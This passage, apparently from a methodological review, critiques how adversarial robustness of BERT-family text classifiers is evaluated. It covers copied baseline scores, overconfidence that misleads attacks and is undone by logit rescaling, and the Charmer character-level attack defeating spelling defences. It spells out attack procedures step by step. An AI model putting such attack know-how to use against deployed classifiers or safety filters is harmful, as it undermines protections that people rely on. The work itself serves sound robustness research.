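Researchers in this field have long copied published scores, and some disclose it. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, proposed RSE, which replaces random words with synonyms during both training and use. The main method they compared it with was SEM, which gives all the synonyms in a group the same word vector. SEM's code was not public, so Wang and Wang cited its published scores and said that they had.

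The 2025 paper described the experimental settings as the same, but the underlying models differed. On AG News, SEM's convolutional network had 88.7% clean accuracy and RSE's had 94.8%. Wang and Wang recognised this problem and also compared how far each model's accuracy fell under attack. Their version of the PWWS attack replaced words only with synonyms, whereas the original also swaps names.

SEM's scores in the GBM paper suggest how much such differences can matter. These are accuracies under PWWS on IMDB:

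| Network | RSE | SEM, as cited by Wang and Wang | SEM, in Bouri and Saoud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 79.3% | 76.1% | 61.9% |
| Convolutional network | 81.2% | 71.1% | 62.2% |

On the LSTM, SEM's two scores are 14.2 points apart, while RSE beats the cited score by only 3.2 points. A difference between the tests could easily have created that lead or hidden a larger one.

Copying scores from earlier work doesn't always make the new method look better. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes masking random words, letting a language model fill the gaps, and averaging the classifier's outputs over several restored versions of the text. The paper reports its own rerun of FreeLB, but its FreeLB++ scores match Li and colleagues' to the decimal under both TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

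| IMDB under TextFooler | Li and colleagues | *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| FreeLB | 29.4% | 7.3% |
| FreeLB++ | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| Purification | not tested | 51.0% |

Undefended BERT and FreeLB both did much worse in the purification paper's test, so FreeLB++ would probably have done worse there too. Purification's 5.7-point lead may therefore understate its real advantage. FreeLB's training settings also differed, so it is hard to estimate by how much.

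Mixed scores can also spread from paper to paper. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024), which uses a large language model to clean up texts, gives the same 7.3% for FreeLB and 45.3% for FreeLB++, as does *MaskPure*. In both tables FreeLB++ leads FreeLB by 38 points, but its lead was 15.9 points when Li and colleagues tested the two together.

*MaskPure* also lists RanMASK at 68.6% under TextFooler on AG News. Zeng and colleagues reported the same figure for the version that masks 5% of the words and takes a vote, but they warned that this score could mislead. *MaskPure* does not mention this beside the number.

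### Reasons to copy, and a partial safeguard

Rerunning rival defences can take a lot of computation. In Li and colleagues' test, TextFooler needed an average of 488 queries per IMDB review against undefended BERT and 1,702 against SAFER. SAFER runs the model on 16 copies of the review for each query, so one attack takes about 27,000 passes through the model. With the 20,000 copies that Text-CRS needed for its certificates, one attack would take about 34 million passes. This may be why Text-CRS's developers used ready-made adversarial texts.

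Smaller samples save money but give noisier results. The 2022 purification paper used 100 texts for its secondary experiments because attacks on a defended model were slow, and the *MaskPure* tests on IMDB also used 100. A score near 50% on 100 texts has a standard error of five percentage points.

Code may be missing or incomplete, as it was for SEM. Text-CRS compares its method with CISS only on BERT, because CISS came with no training or certification code for other models.

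Researchers may also copy published scores because they worry about misconfiguring a rival method and making it look weak. Those scores come from people with no stake in the new paper, but the safest source is the rival's own designers, who had every reason to tune their method well. Most of the copied rows in the GBM paper come from Li and colleagues, who had a competing method of their own and did not retune the others. Copying their numbers also copies the effects of any misconfiguration.

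One partial safeguard is to rerun a cheap model that appears in both tests, such as undefended BERT. The authors of *Fooling the Textual Fooler* did more than this, rerunning five of Li and colleagues' defences under the same caps on changed words, synonyms and queries. They don't state a similarity threshold. These are the accuracies under TextFooler:

| Model | IMDB, Li and colleagues | IMDB, rerun | AG News, Li and colleagues | AG News, rerun |
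|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 10.3% | 11.9% | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| ASCC | 19.4% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 41.2% |
| InfoBERT | 19.2% | 25.3% | 31.8% | 47.5% |
| FreeLB | 29.4% | 28.9% | 31.6% | 49.9% |
| RanMASK | 22.0% | 35.8% | 37.9% | 54.6% |
| SAFER | 39.5% | 50.5% | 31.8% | 46.7% |

On AG News, comparing undefended BERT's scores in the two tests would have been enough to reveal the mismatch. Every model scored 13 to 18 points higher in the rerun, so copying a model's original score into the rerun's table would have been badly unfair to that model. FreeLB++, for instance, would have been listed at 51.5%, below RanMASK, although it easily beat RanMASK in the original test.

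The same check would have been misleading on IMDB. Undefended BERT and FreeLB came within two points of their earlier scores, but SAFER gained 11 points and RanMASK nearly 14. The check can reveal a bad match, but passing it doesn't guarantee that a copied score for a randomised defence is safe to use.

### A rerun that would settle the ranking

The simplest fair test would be to run the same TextFooler code on the same 1,000 unmodified IMDB reviews, separately against GBM, Text-CRS, SAFER and FreeLB++. For each defence, testers should also attack an undefended model with the same architecture, to separate the effect of the defence from that of the network. They should run each attack with and without a 10% cap on changed words, since the existing scores come from both kinds of test.

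Testers should run the attack on Text-CRS and SAFER with averaged scores as well as with votes. To save computation, the attacker could search with a modest number of copies, and the testers could then check each altered review with many more. The table should report certified accuracy on the unmodified reviews in a separate column and state the permitted changes.

The testers could also repeat the Text-CRS experiment by giving all four defences the same altered reviews, generated by attacking an undefended model. GBM would then take the test that produced the 84.4%, and the experiment would take little compute because it needs no search for new adversarial texts. The direct attack should still decide the ranking. If GBM stayed near 90% under that attack while the same model without the defence fell to around 10%, Bouri and Saoud would have strong evidence for their method, regardless of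 Text-CRS's score.

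## Overconfident models that mislead the attacker's search

Majority voting stalls TextFooler's search by hiding the model's probabilities. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that training can accidentally have the same effect by making a model so confident that its probabilities barely move when a word changes.

### Calibration and temperature

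A well-calibrated model is right as often as its confidence suggests. Of the texts it labels with 90% confidence, about 90% should have the correct label. Formally, if ĉ is the predicted label, c* the correct one and p the model's confidence in ĉ, then

P(ĉ = c* | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1

Classifiers turn their logits l₁, …, l_C into probabilities with the softmax function. A temperature T changes how confident the result is:

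P(c | x; T) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(l_i / T)

The usual temperature is 1. Lowering it pushes the top probability towards 1, and raising it pushes all the probabilities towards 1/C. Temperature divides every logit by the same number, so the order of the logits, the predicted label and the clean accuracy don't change.

Suppose a model gives a film review a logit of 3 for "positive" and 1 for "negative". One swap brings the logits closer together, and a second flips the predicted label. The table gives the probability of "positive" at three temperatures.

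| Text | Logits | T = 1 | T = 0.01 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0, 1.0 | 0.881 | 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0.50050 |
| First swap | 2.5, 1.5 | 0.731 | 1 − 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.50025 |
| Both swaps | 1.9, 2.1 | 0.450 | 0.000000002 | 0.49995 |

At T = 1, the first swap lowers the probability by 15 points, so the attacker keeps the swap and succeeds with the second. At T = 0.01, the first swap still halves the gap between the logits, but the probabilities before and after it both round to 1 in the 32-bit format that programs usually use. The attacker sees no improvement and abandons the swap, although both swaps together would still fool the model.

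Raina and colleagues describe the attacker's signal as noisy. With only two classes, rounding probably causes most of that noise. In exact arithmetic, a wider gap between the two logits always means a higher probability for the predicted class, so TextFooler would rank the words identically at any temperature. In practice, when they compared TextFooler's rankings for an ordinary model and an overconfident copy, the average rank correlation was only 0.29 (identical rankings would give 1).

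### Scores before and after rescaling

An attacker who can see the logits can undo the effect:

1. Using a labelled validation set, the attacker finds the temperature that minimises Σ −log P(correct label | x; T), a standard way to calibrate a model.
2. The attacker divides the logits by that temperature and runs the usual attack on the rescaled probabilities.
3. The attacker gives the resulting texts to the original model, which assigns the same labels as the rescaled one.

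Raina and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa (another relative of BERT) on MR, AG News and a set of tweets labelled by emotion. They used four attacks with TextAttack's default settings: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and DeepWordBug. These are the results for DeBERTa on MR under TextFooler, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | Average confidence, clean texts | Accuracy, default attack | Accuracy, rescaled attack |
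|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.1% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Undefended, very low temperature | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Undefended, gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD, gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| ASCC, gradient normalisation | 99.97% | 54.3% | 15.1% |
| PGD | 97.6% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| ASCC | 97.5% | 15.1% | 15.1% |

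The second row has no defence and its labels are identical to the first row's, yet it appears to beat ordinary PGD by 34 points. On AG News, the same trick raised undefended DeBERTa's score from 31.6% to 84.8%.

Raina and colleagues adapted DDi-AT (adversarial training with Danskin's Descent Direction) from image classification to text. It lost nearly all its apparent gain when they rescaled the logits. They traced its overconfidence to gradient normalisation, which scales every training update to the same length. Updates normally shrink as the training loss approaches zero, so normalised updates presumably keep pushing the logits apart long after the model has learned the labels.

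PGD and ASCC lost a large apparent gain only when Raina and colleagues added gradient normalisation to them. The ordinary versions scored the same before and after rescaling, as did FreeLB and data augmentation. The experiments therefore don't cast doubt on the earlier results for those methods in general. (The rescaled scores for normalised ASCC match ordinary ASCC's to the last digit under all four attacks, so that row may contain a copying mistake.)

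The default attack can also lead researchers to choose the wrong version of a defence. Raina and colleagues varied how many adversarial examples DDi-AT used for each text and how many steps it took to find each one. These are the accuracies under PWWS on MR:

| Examples | Steps | Default attack | Rescaled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 5 | 55.5% | 31.1% |
| 3 | 7 | 40.1% | 31.2% |
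| 5 | 5 | 50.6% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 7 | 31.7% | 29.9% |

The version that scores highest under the default attack scores lowest after rescaling. Some of the default scores also vary greatly between training runs, and the version with five examples and five steps has a standard deviation of 21 points.

Models with too little confidence can also mislead an attacker. A very high temperature raised undefended DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler by 3 points on MR and 28 on AG News. Ordinary calibration failed to correct this on MR, so Raina and colleagues searched for the temperature that made DeepWordBug most successful on the validation set. With that temperature, TextFooler brought accuracy back down to 17.8%. This search is much slower because it runs an attack at every temperature it tries.

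Transferred examples were a weaker attack on DDi-AT than rescaling. When Raina and colleagues attacked an undefended DeBERTa with TextFooler and gave the altered texts to DDi-AT, it classified 52.5% of them correctly, nearly three times its accuracy under the rescaled attack.

One objection to rescaling is that some services return only rounded probabilities. If the top probability always rounds to 1, the attacker cannot recover the logits, so an overconfident model does resist this kind of search. As with voting, though, anyone can give an undefended model the same protection, in this case by lowering its temperature.

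### Training at high temperature

Raina and colleagues also used temperature as a defence. During training, they divided the logits by a large temperature T, which brings the class probabilities closer together, so the model has to learn logits that are further apart to fit the labels. They hoped this would move each text further from the boundary between classes.

When they removed the temperature after training, as one normally would, the model was extremely overconfident. DeBERTa trained on MR with T = 200 scored 56.6% under the default TextFooler attack and 26.8% after rescaling. The comparison model, which had the same gradient normalisation but T = 1, scored 18.8% after rescaling. The apparent gain of 37.8 points therefore splits into two parts:

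56.6 − 18.8 = (26.8 − 18.8) + (56.6 − 26.8) = 8.0 + 29.8

About four-fifths of the apparent gain in robustness disappears when the attacker rescales the logits. The remaining 8 points are better evidence of robustness, and high-temperature training also raised accuracy after rescaling under PWWS, BAE and DeepWordBug. It improved the PGD, FreeLB and ASCC defences against all four attacks. For a model already trained on DeepWordBug's outputs, it helped against the other three attacks but lowered accuracy against DeepWordBug by a point.

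The gain depends heavily on the dataset. On AG News, raising the training temperature from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. When Raina and colleagues used only about a tenth of the training texts, the same change raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%. They could not explain the difference.

They also cite the model's resistance to transferred examples, of which it classified 46.9% correctly. This is weak support, because DDi-AT also resisted transferred examples and almost all of its gain was illusory. The explanation about distance from the boundary is also incomplete. If training multiplies every logit by ten, a word swap moves the logits ten times as far, so the attack is no harder.

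### High-temperature training in the 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin included this defence in their benchmark as TTSO (training-time temperature scaling optimisation). They compared it with PGD, FreeLB, TA-VAT, Flooding-X and two forms of label smoothing, and added their own variant, TTSO++. Their six datasets were SST-2, MR, MRPC (paraphrases), SciTail (inference from science texts), and SIQA and CSQA (commonsense questions).

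The evaluation used two old attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, on the four datasets other than the commonsense ones. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler.

| Dataset | Undefended | Best of the six other defences | TTSO | TTSO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.6% | 15.5% (adversarial label smoothing) | 41.6% | 43.3% |
| MR | 3.9% | 13.6% (standard label smoothing) | 35.3% | 38.1% |
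| MRPC | 2.3% | 11.5% (FreeLB) | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| SciTail | 44.5% | 52.2% (TA-VAT) | 52.0% | 54.5% |

The temperature methods also led by wide margins on the first three datasets under TextBugger, and when the model was RoBERTa or DeBERTa. On the commonsense questions, which Wang and Lin attacked only with TextFooler, TTSO gained about a point over undefended RoBERTa. TTSO++ gained 5.0 points on SIQA and 2.7 on CSQA.

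TTSO++ adjusts the training temperature for each text:

T = 10 + 0.5 × H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities. With two classes, it is at most 0.69 when measured in natural logarithms, so T stays between 10 and 10.35. Such a small change is unlikely to make a model much more robust. Wang and Lin do not report the spread between training runs, so TTSO++'s lead of one to three points in the table may be due to chance.

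A more serious problem is that the paper describes no temperature rescaling during the attacks. It says TTSO corrects overconfidence, but training at T = 10 and testing at T = 1 should increase it. To be 97% confident at T = 10, a two-class model needs a gap of about 35 between its logits. At T = 1, that gap gives a probability within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, which rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point.

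Raina and colleagues also trained models at T = 10 on MR and did rescale the logits. The table compares the percentage-point gains in accuracy under TextFooler.

| Model | Raina and colleagues: T = 1 → T = 10, rescaled | Gain | Wang and Lin: undefended → TTSO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 21.01% → 25.88% | 4.87 | 3.94% → 35.27% | 31.33 |
| RoBERTa | 17.01% → 21.96% | 4.95 | 6.75% → 42.40% | 35.65 |
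| DeBERTa | 18.79% → 23.23% | 4.44 | 9.94% → 47.84% | 37.90 |

Rescaling is probably the main reason the gains differ, but other settings clearly differed too. Undefended BERT scores 17 points lower in Wang and Lin's test, although both teams used TextAttack's defaults. Raina and colleagues also used gradient normalisation in their high-temperature training. The comparison therefore cannot show exactly how much of TTSO's gain is real.

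The query counts also suggest a misdirected search. With RoBERTa on SST-2, adversarial label smoothing scored 52.5% under TextBugger and TTSO scored 56.8%, but the attacker averaged 49 queries per text against label smoothing and 102 against TTSO. Wang and Lin treat a high query count as a sign of robustness, but an attacker who cannot tell good swaps from bad ones would also try many more words before succeeding or giving up.

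TTSO's scores are valid upper bounds on its worst-case accuracy, but its first place is unproven. If its gain for BERT on MR were only the 4.9 points that Raina and colleagues found, it would score about 8.8% and rank fourth among the seven existing defences, behind PGD and both forms of label smoothing. Testing on entire datasets reduces sampling error, but an attack that systematically misses successful swaps will miss them on the full test set too.

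### Flooding-X in 2022 and 2025

Flooding-X did much worse in Wang and Lin's benchmark than in the paper that introduced it. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, built it on flooding, a method that stops the training loss J from settling near zero. Flooding replaces the loss with

|J − b| + b

where b is the chosen flood level. Above b, training proceeds as usual. Below it, the updates reverse direction and raise the loss again. Liu and colleagues choose b by checking whether updates that help the model on one batch of texts also help on others. When they stop helping, the model is starting to memorise its training data, and the loss at about that point becomes the flood level.

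These are the results for BERT without and with Flooding-X:

| Dataset and attack | Liu and colleagues | Wang and Lin |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 10.8% → 34.9% | 6.6% → 11.6% |
| SST-2, TextBugger | 41.3% → 51.7% | 28.1% → 30.4% |
| MRPC, TextFooler | 6.4% → 19.9% | 2.3% → 7.5% |
| MRPC, TextBugger | 12.0% → 22.3% | 3.3% → 7.9% |

Wang and Lin's conclusion that Flooding-X consistently underperforms is too strong for BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler, where the method beat PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT. With RoBERTa and DeBERTa on the same dataset, however, it did worse than no defence under both attacks.

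Their result has some independent support. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, tried plain flooding with BERT on SST-2 and got between 4.1% and 7.5% under TextFooler, compared with 7.0% for the undefended model. They say this contradicts the 2022 paper. The three teams' training settings on SST-2 were quite different:

| Setting | Liu and colleagues | Zhu and Rao | Wang and Lin |
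|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts | about 67,000 | 67,349, less 10% for validation | 6,920 |
| Training length | 10 epochs | Not stated for this test | 4 epochs |
| Flood level | Chosen by comparing batches | 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.05 | Not stated |
| Choice of model | Last checkpoint | Not stated | Learning rate with the best validation accuracy |

An epoch is one pass through the training texts, so Liu and colleagues' model was trained on about 670,000 texts, counting repeats, while Wang and Lin's was trained on about 28,000.

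Training length is the most likely cause of the weak results in 2025. Flooding changes nothing until the loss drops below b, and Liu and colleagues saw robustness climb steeply only from the seventh epoch, whereas Wang and Lin stopped training after four. They also chose the learning rate by clean accuracy, which may have favoured a less robust model. The smaller training set is a less convincing explanation, because the gain also shrank on MRPC, where the training set was the same size in both papers. Zhu and Rao also found no real benefit when training on nearly all of the larger SST-2 set.

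The flood level could matter just as much, because Liu and colleagues found that even slight changes to it greatly affected robustness. Wang and Lin offer a different explanation, that flooding keeps the model from learning the fine distinctions it needs to resist attacks, but they did not test it.

The 2022 gain could also be partly illusory, since Liu and colleagues did not rescale the logits either. Extreme overconfidence seems less likely here than with TTSO, because a training loss of 0.05 on a text corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the correct label. However, a few badly misclassified texts could keep the average loss at that level while the model was almost certain about all the others. Only repeating the attack with rescaled logits would settle this.

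## Character-level attacks left out of defence papers

Bouri and Saoud tested GBM only against attacks that replace whole words. They left out misspellings because spell checkers can often deal with them, citing *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019). Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) challenge this common view in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. Their attack, Charmer, edits single characters. On SST-2, it made BERT misclassify every sentence that the model had first classified correctly, and it did the same against two spelling defences when the attacker could change any character.

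### What the spelling defence had to withstand

Pruthi and colleagues put a word recogniser in front of the classifier. The recogniser predicts the intended word at each position in a possibly misspelled sentence, and the classifier receives only these predictions. The recogniser represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. Its vocabulary has 10,000 words. In the version that held up best under most attacks, the recogniser replaces any word it cannot identify with "a", which leaves an attacker fewer ways to influence the classifier.

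The table gives BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences.

| Protection | Clean | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline, an existing spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recogniser | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The recogniser helps a great deal, but two edits still lower its score by 20 points, compared with 34 for the ordinary spell checker. Even these results are a weak basis for ignoring misspellings.

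The attacker was also limited to edits that swapped two neighbouring letters, dropped a letter, added one, or replaced one with one from an adjacent key on the keyboard. It could not change the first or last letter of a word, and it could not edit very common words or words of fewer than four letters. Pruthi and colleagues took these limits from research showing that people can read words with jumbled inner letters if the first and last stay in place. They also checked 50 successfully attacked reviews and found 48 kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

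However, the limits on the attacker happen to suit the defence. Swapping inner letters cannot change how the recogniser represents a word, so its accuracy stays at exactly 88.3% after one swap or two. The recogniser depends much more on the first and last letters, which the attacker was not allowed to change.

Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted single edit, so 75.0% is the worst-case accuracy for one edit of these kinds. For two edits, they kept the most damaging first edit and then searched for a second, so 68.0% is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, as they point out.

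### How Charmer searches

Charmer is a score-based attack that inserts, deletes or replaces at most 20 characters on AG News and 10 on the other datasets.

1. The attacker lists every place where an edit could go. A text of L characters has 2L + 1 of them, counting each character, each gap between characters and both ends.
2. The attacker puts a space in each place in turn (or deletes the space already there) and asks the victim model for its scores. The 20 places that bring the model closest to a mistake go through to the next step.
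3. In each of these places, the attacker tries every character that occurs in the dataset, as well as deletion.
4. The attacker keeps the most damaging edit. If the label has changed, the attack has succeeded. If not, the attacker ranks all the places again in the edited text and looks for another edit.

DeepWordBug and TextBugger do not repeat the ranking after an edit, so they can miss edits that become useful only in combination.

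With n places and an alphabet of |Γ| characters, one edit takes about

(2L + 1) + n × (|Γ| + 1)

queries. SST-2 sentences have 214 places on average and an alphabet of 55 characters, which makes 214 + 20 × 56, or about 1,330 queries per edit. A quicker version, Charmer-Fast, tries characters in only the highest-ranked place.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the attacks on undefended BERT and measured their success rate, the average number of character edits and the average time per text.

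| Attack | SST-2 success | Edits | Seconds | AG News success | Edits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 100.00% | 1.47 | 1.27 | 98.51% | 3.68 | 8.74 |
| Charmer-Fast | 100.00% | 1.74 | 0.34 | 95.86% | 4.85 | 3.12 |
| TextFooler | 95.16% | 17.17 | 0.90 | 78.98% | 53.18 | 3.75 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 3.74 | 0.22 | 60.51% | 11.75 | 0.81 |
| TextBugger | 68.49% | 5.97 | 1.75 | 50.85% | 19.79 | 1.53 |

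The table shows how much a test can miss when TextBugger is its only source of misspellings, as it was in Li and colleagues' benchmark and in Wang and Lin's. It doesn't show that Charmer's search is better than TextFooler's, because the attacks allow different edits and have different constraints.

Even a few character edits can change a text's meaning. In one MNLI example, Charmer turned "not able" into "Got able", which removes the negation.

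### Lifting the limits one at a time

Abad Rocamora and colleagues then attacked two spelling defences on SST-2. One was Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser. The other was robust encodings, a 2020 method by Jones and colleagues that gives every word in a cluster the same encoding, so that a typo is less likely to change the classifier's input. The attacker started with five limits based on the tests in the original papers. The table shows Charmer's success rate when the attacker could ignore one limit but not the other four.

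| Limit lifted | Word recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Change each word at most once | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Leave words under four characters alone | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Leave the last character alone | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Leave the first character alone | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| All five | 100.00% | 100.00% |

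Clean accuracy was 88.53% with the word recogniser and 83.94% with robust encodings. With all five limits in place, accuracy under attack, inferred from the attack success rates, was about 26% with the word recogniser and 83% with robust encodings, a 57-point lead for robust encodings. When the attacker could also use spaces, punctuation and other characters, accuracy fell to 0.7% and 1.6%. The lead that would have justified choosing robust encodings shrank to 0.9 points.

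Spaces are a particular problem because they split a word in two, and both defences then treat each piece as a separate word. The word recogniser turned "ch rming" into "cold running", and robust encodings turned "asto nding" into "also nothing". Most readers would still understand the misspelled versions.

Even with all five limits, Charmer succeeded against the word recogniser on 70% of the sentences. Pruthi and colleagues' two-edit attack cut accuracy from 88.3% to 68.0%, a success rate of 23%. Charmer could make up to ten edits and was not restricted to adjacent keys, although the underlying classifiers also differed. The two-edit cap may therefore have helped the defence as much as the rules about which letters could change.

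Results on sentence pairs were broadly similar. Allowing Charmer to use characters other than lowercase letters raised its success against robust encodings from 2.93% to 96.63% on MNLI, and from 1.05% to 94.62% on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. Its success against the word recogniser rose less on QNLI, from 43.05% to 65.53%.

On RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, with two roughly balanced labels, robust encodings had a clean accuracy of 48.74%. They seemed to do better against Charmer, which succeeded only 65.93% of the time even with no limits, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that a model that always gave the same answer would get about 50% right and could never be fooled.

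The limits can be defended because they keep each word readable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that sentence classification depends on the overall meaning, so an attacker can spoil a word without changing it. That seems right for "ch rming" in a favourable review but wrong for "Got able". Their main evidence is edit counts and an automatic similarity score, which cannot show how many of the successful attacks are fair.

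### A word-level defence under both kinds of attack

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained BERT on SST-2 against TextGrad, a word-level attack that uses the model's gradients, and compared it with BERT trained against one-edit Charmer. Both results are averages over five runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler success | One-edit Charmer success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43% | 95.16% | 64.02% |
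| Against TextGrad | 80.94% | 71.36% | 67.34% |
| Against Charmer | 87.20% | 95.17% | 20.34% |

These figures imply that a model trained against TextGrad keeps about 23% accuracy under TextFooler, while one trained against Charmer keeps 4%. Under one-edit Charmer, the TextGrad-trained model keeps about 26% and the Charmer-trained model about 69%. A paper that reported only one of these attacks could therefore recommend either defence, depending on which attack it used.

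The paper concludes that word-level training makes a model less robust to character edits. The evidence is thin, because Charmer's success rose by only 3.3 points and its standard deviation across the five runs was 4.9. The standard model's scores also match those of TextAttack's ready-made BERT, so it probably had a different training recipe. A safer conclusion is that the word-level defence gave no protection against character edits. This result comes from one defence on one dataset, and FreeLB++ or SAFER might behave differently.

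### A 2026 benchmark that could not afford its strongest attack

Charmer also works on much newer models. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested decision models, which choose an option, judge a statement or give a score instead of writing a reply. The researchers built their attacks against the model Jev, using eight methods that edit text. In one case, Charmer changed "god awful" to "god aiful" in a film review, and Jev's probability for the correct label, negative, fell from 100% to 12%.

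Since an edit might destroy the information needed for the right answer, Lan and colleagues gave the altered texts to two other language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An attack passed the check only if both still gave the correct answer. These are the success rates on the four groups of tasks where all eight methods ran:

| Task group | Charmer, unchecked | Charmer, checked | TextFooler, checked | All eight methods, checked | Without Charmer and SememePSO, at most |
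|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.9% | 59.2% | 12.2% | 70.4% | 40.8% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 95.1% | 28.4% | 6.9% | 52.0% | 27.1% |
| PromptShield (spotting injected instructions) | 92.1% | 56.2% | 15.7% | 68.5% | 30.3% |
| SMS Spam | 83.5% | 50.5% | 2.1% | 54.6% | 11.4% |

Charmer had the highest success rate of any single method in all four groups, with or without the check. The check removed many of its successes, which supports some of the doubts about whether its edits preserve meaning. But a fair edit can fail the check if it also fools one of the checking models, so the checked rates may be too low.

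The benchmark covers 16 groups of text tasks, four of which are in the table. On the other twelve, Lan and colleagues lacked the computing power to run Charmer and SememePSO, a word-substitution attack that uses particle-swarm search. The attacks they did run on those groups had combined checked success rates between 3.3% and 39.7%. Jev therefore looks more robust on each of these twelve groups than on any of the four in the table.

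Much of that difference could come from the missing attacks. The last column of the table adds up the checked success rates of the six remaining methods. This sum is the highest combined rate they could reach, and they would reach it only if no two of them broke the same text. On SMS Spam, dropping Charmer and SememePSO would have cut the combined rate from 54.6% to 11.4% or less. That is close to Jev's 7.5% on choosing a skill for a request, one of the groups without Charmer. The tasks differ, and some may be harder to attack, but readers cannot tell which from the combined rates. Lan and colleagues mark the missing results with dashes, so readers can see which ones are missing.

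Charmer averaged 5,756 queries per text on the four shared groups, compared with 2,027 for SememePSO and 329 for TextFooler. Lan and colleagues did not equalise the query budgets, so Charmer's lead comes partly from searching more.

Reusing altered texts on other models would save money, but it makes a much weaker test. On texts that had passed the check, Charmer's success rate was 93.1% against Jev and between 12.9% and 28.2% against five other models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also found low success rates on AG News, where transferred examples succeeded at most 9.77% of the time.

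### When an omission is reasonable

A paper about word substitution doesn't have to test misspellings if it limits its claims to word substitution. Bouri and Saoud name that threat in their title, and their experiments are relevant to it. Their suggestion that a spell checker would handle the rest is weaker. To support it, they would need to put a spell checker in front of GBM, attack the combined system while allowing added spaces and edits to first and last letters, and report the loss of clean accuracy. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests on SST-2, that loss was 3.9 points for the word recogniser and 8.5 for robust encodings.

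Limiting the characters an attack can use is also fair if the real system enforces the same limit. If a website strips unusual symbols from comments before classifying them, a test of its classifier could reasonably exclude those symbols, but excluding spaces would be hard to justify.

The available tools also influence which attacks researchers choose. Wang and Lin say they used well-established attacks partly because TextAttack has none from after 2020, and OpenAttack, another common library, has a similar gap. Starting with a shared library's attacks makes sense because it removes some of the differences between private implementations. The resulting paper can claim robustness to the named attacks as the library implements them.

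Charmer's absence from the TextAttack library is a poor reason to leave it out. Wang and Lin cite it in their survey of attacks, its code is public, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues had already run it on TextAttack's BERT models. Wang and Lin also left out older attacks that were in the library, including BERT-Attack, which had exposed FreeLB++'s weakness on AG News. TextAttack also includes a version of Pruthi and colleagues' attack, but its default limits on word length, repeated edits, common words and the number of words changed help spelling defences about as much as they did in 2019.

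Li and colleagues left out genetic and particle-swarm attacks because these were slow and did poorly when limited to 50 queries per word. Leaving them out is reasonable if the real system can enforce such a limit, for instance by blocking users who send too many similar texts. It is also reasonable if a search that takes less computation finds about as many failures, and Morris and colleagues' comparison of greedy and genetic search under equal constraints gives some support for this. Results obtained under a query limit can support a claim of robustness to attackers who stay within it, but they are weak evidence of robustness to someone who has a copy of the model and can query it freely.

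A budget designed for word swaps can also make other attacks look weak. For an average AG News story, Li and colleagues' cap allows 2,200 queries. Charmer needs 20 × 83 = 1,660 queries to try out characters for each edit, not counting the ranking step, so it could complete at most one edit, but it needed an average of 3.68 edits against undefended BERT. SememePSO is another reason not to dismiss slow attacks. With no common budget, it had a higher checked success rate than TextFooler on all four shared groups in DecisionRobust, although its different source of substitutes may explain some of this.

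For an ordinary BERT classifier, computing time is a weak reason to leave out character-level attacks. At the speeds Abad Rocamora and colleagues report on a single A100 graphics card, attacking 1,000 AG News stories with Charmer would take about two and a half hours. Charmer-Fast would take 52 minutes, slightly less than TextFooler. In *OSCR-Attack*, Kong, Liu and colleagues also attribute the neglect of character-level attacks to the computation they require, and propose learning which characters to insert and where, in one go, instead of testing the options one by one.

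Running time is a better excuse for leaving Charmer out of tests of randomised smoothing. If every query needs 100 copies of the text, as SAFER's did on AG News in Li and colleagues' benchmark, the same Charmer run could take ten days. Testing 100 stories instead of 1,000 would cut that to about one day. The standard error could then be as high as five percentage points, but that is small compared with the differences of 40 points or more that Charmer made in some of these tests.

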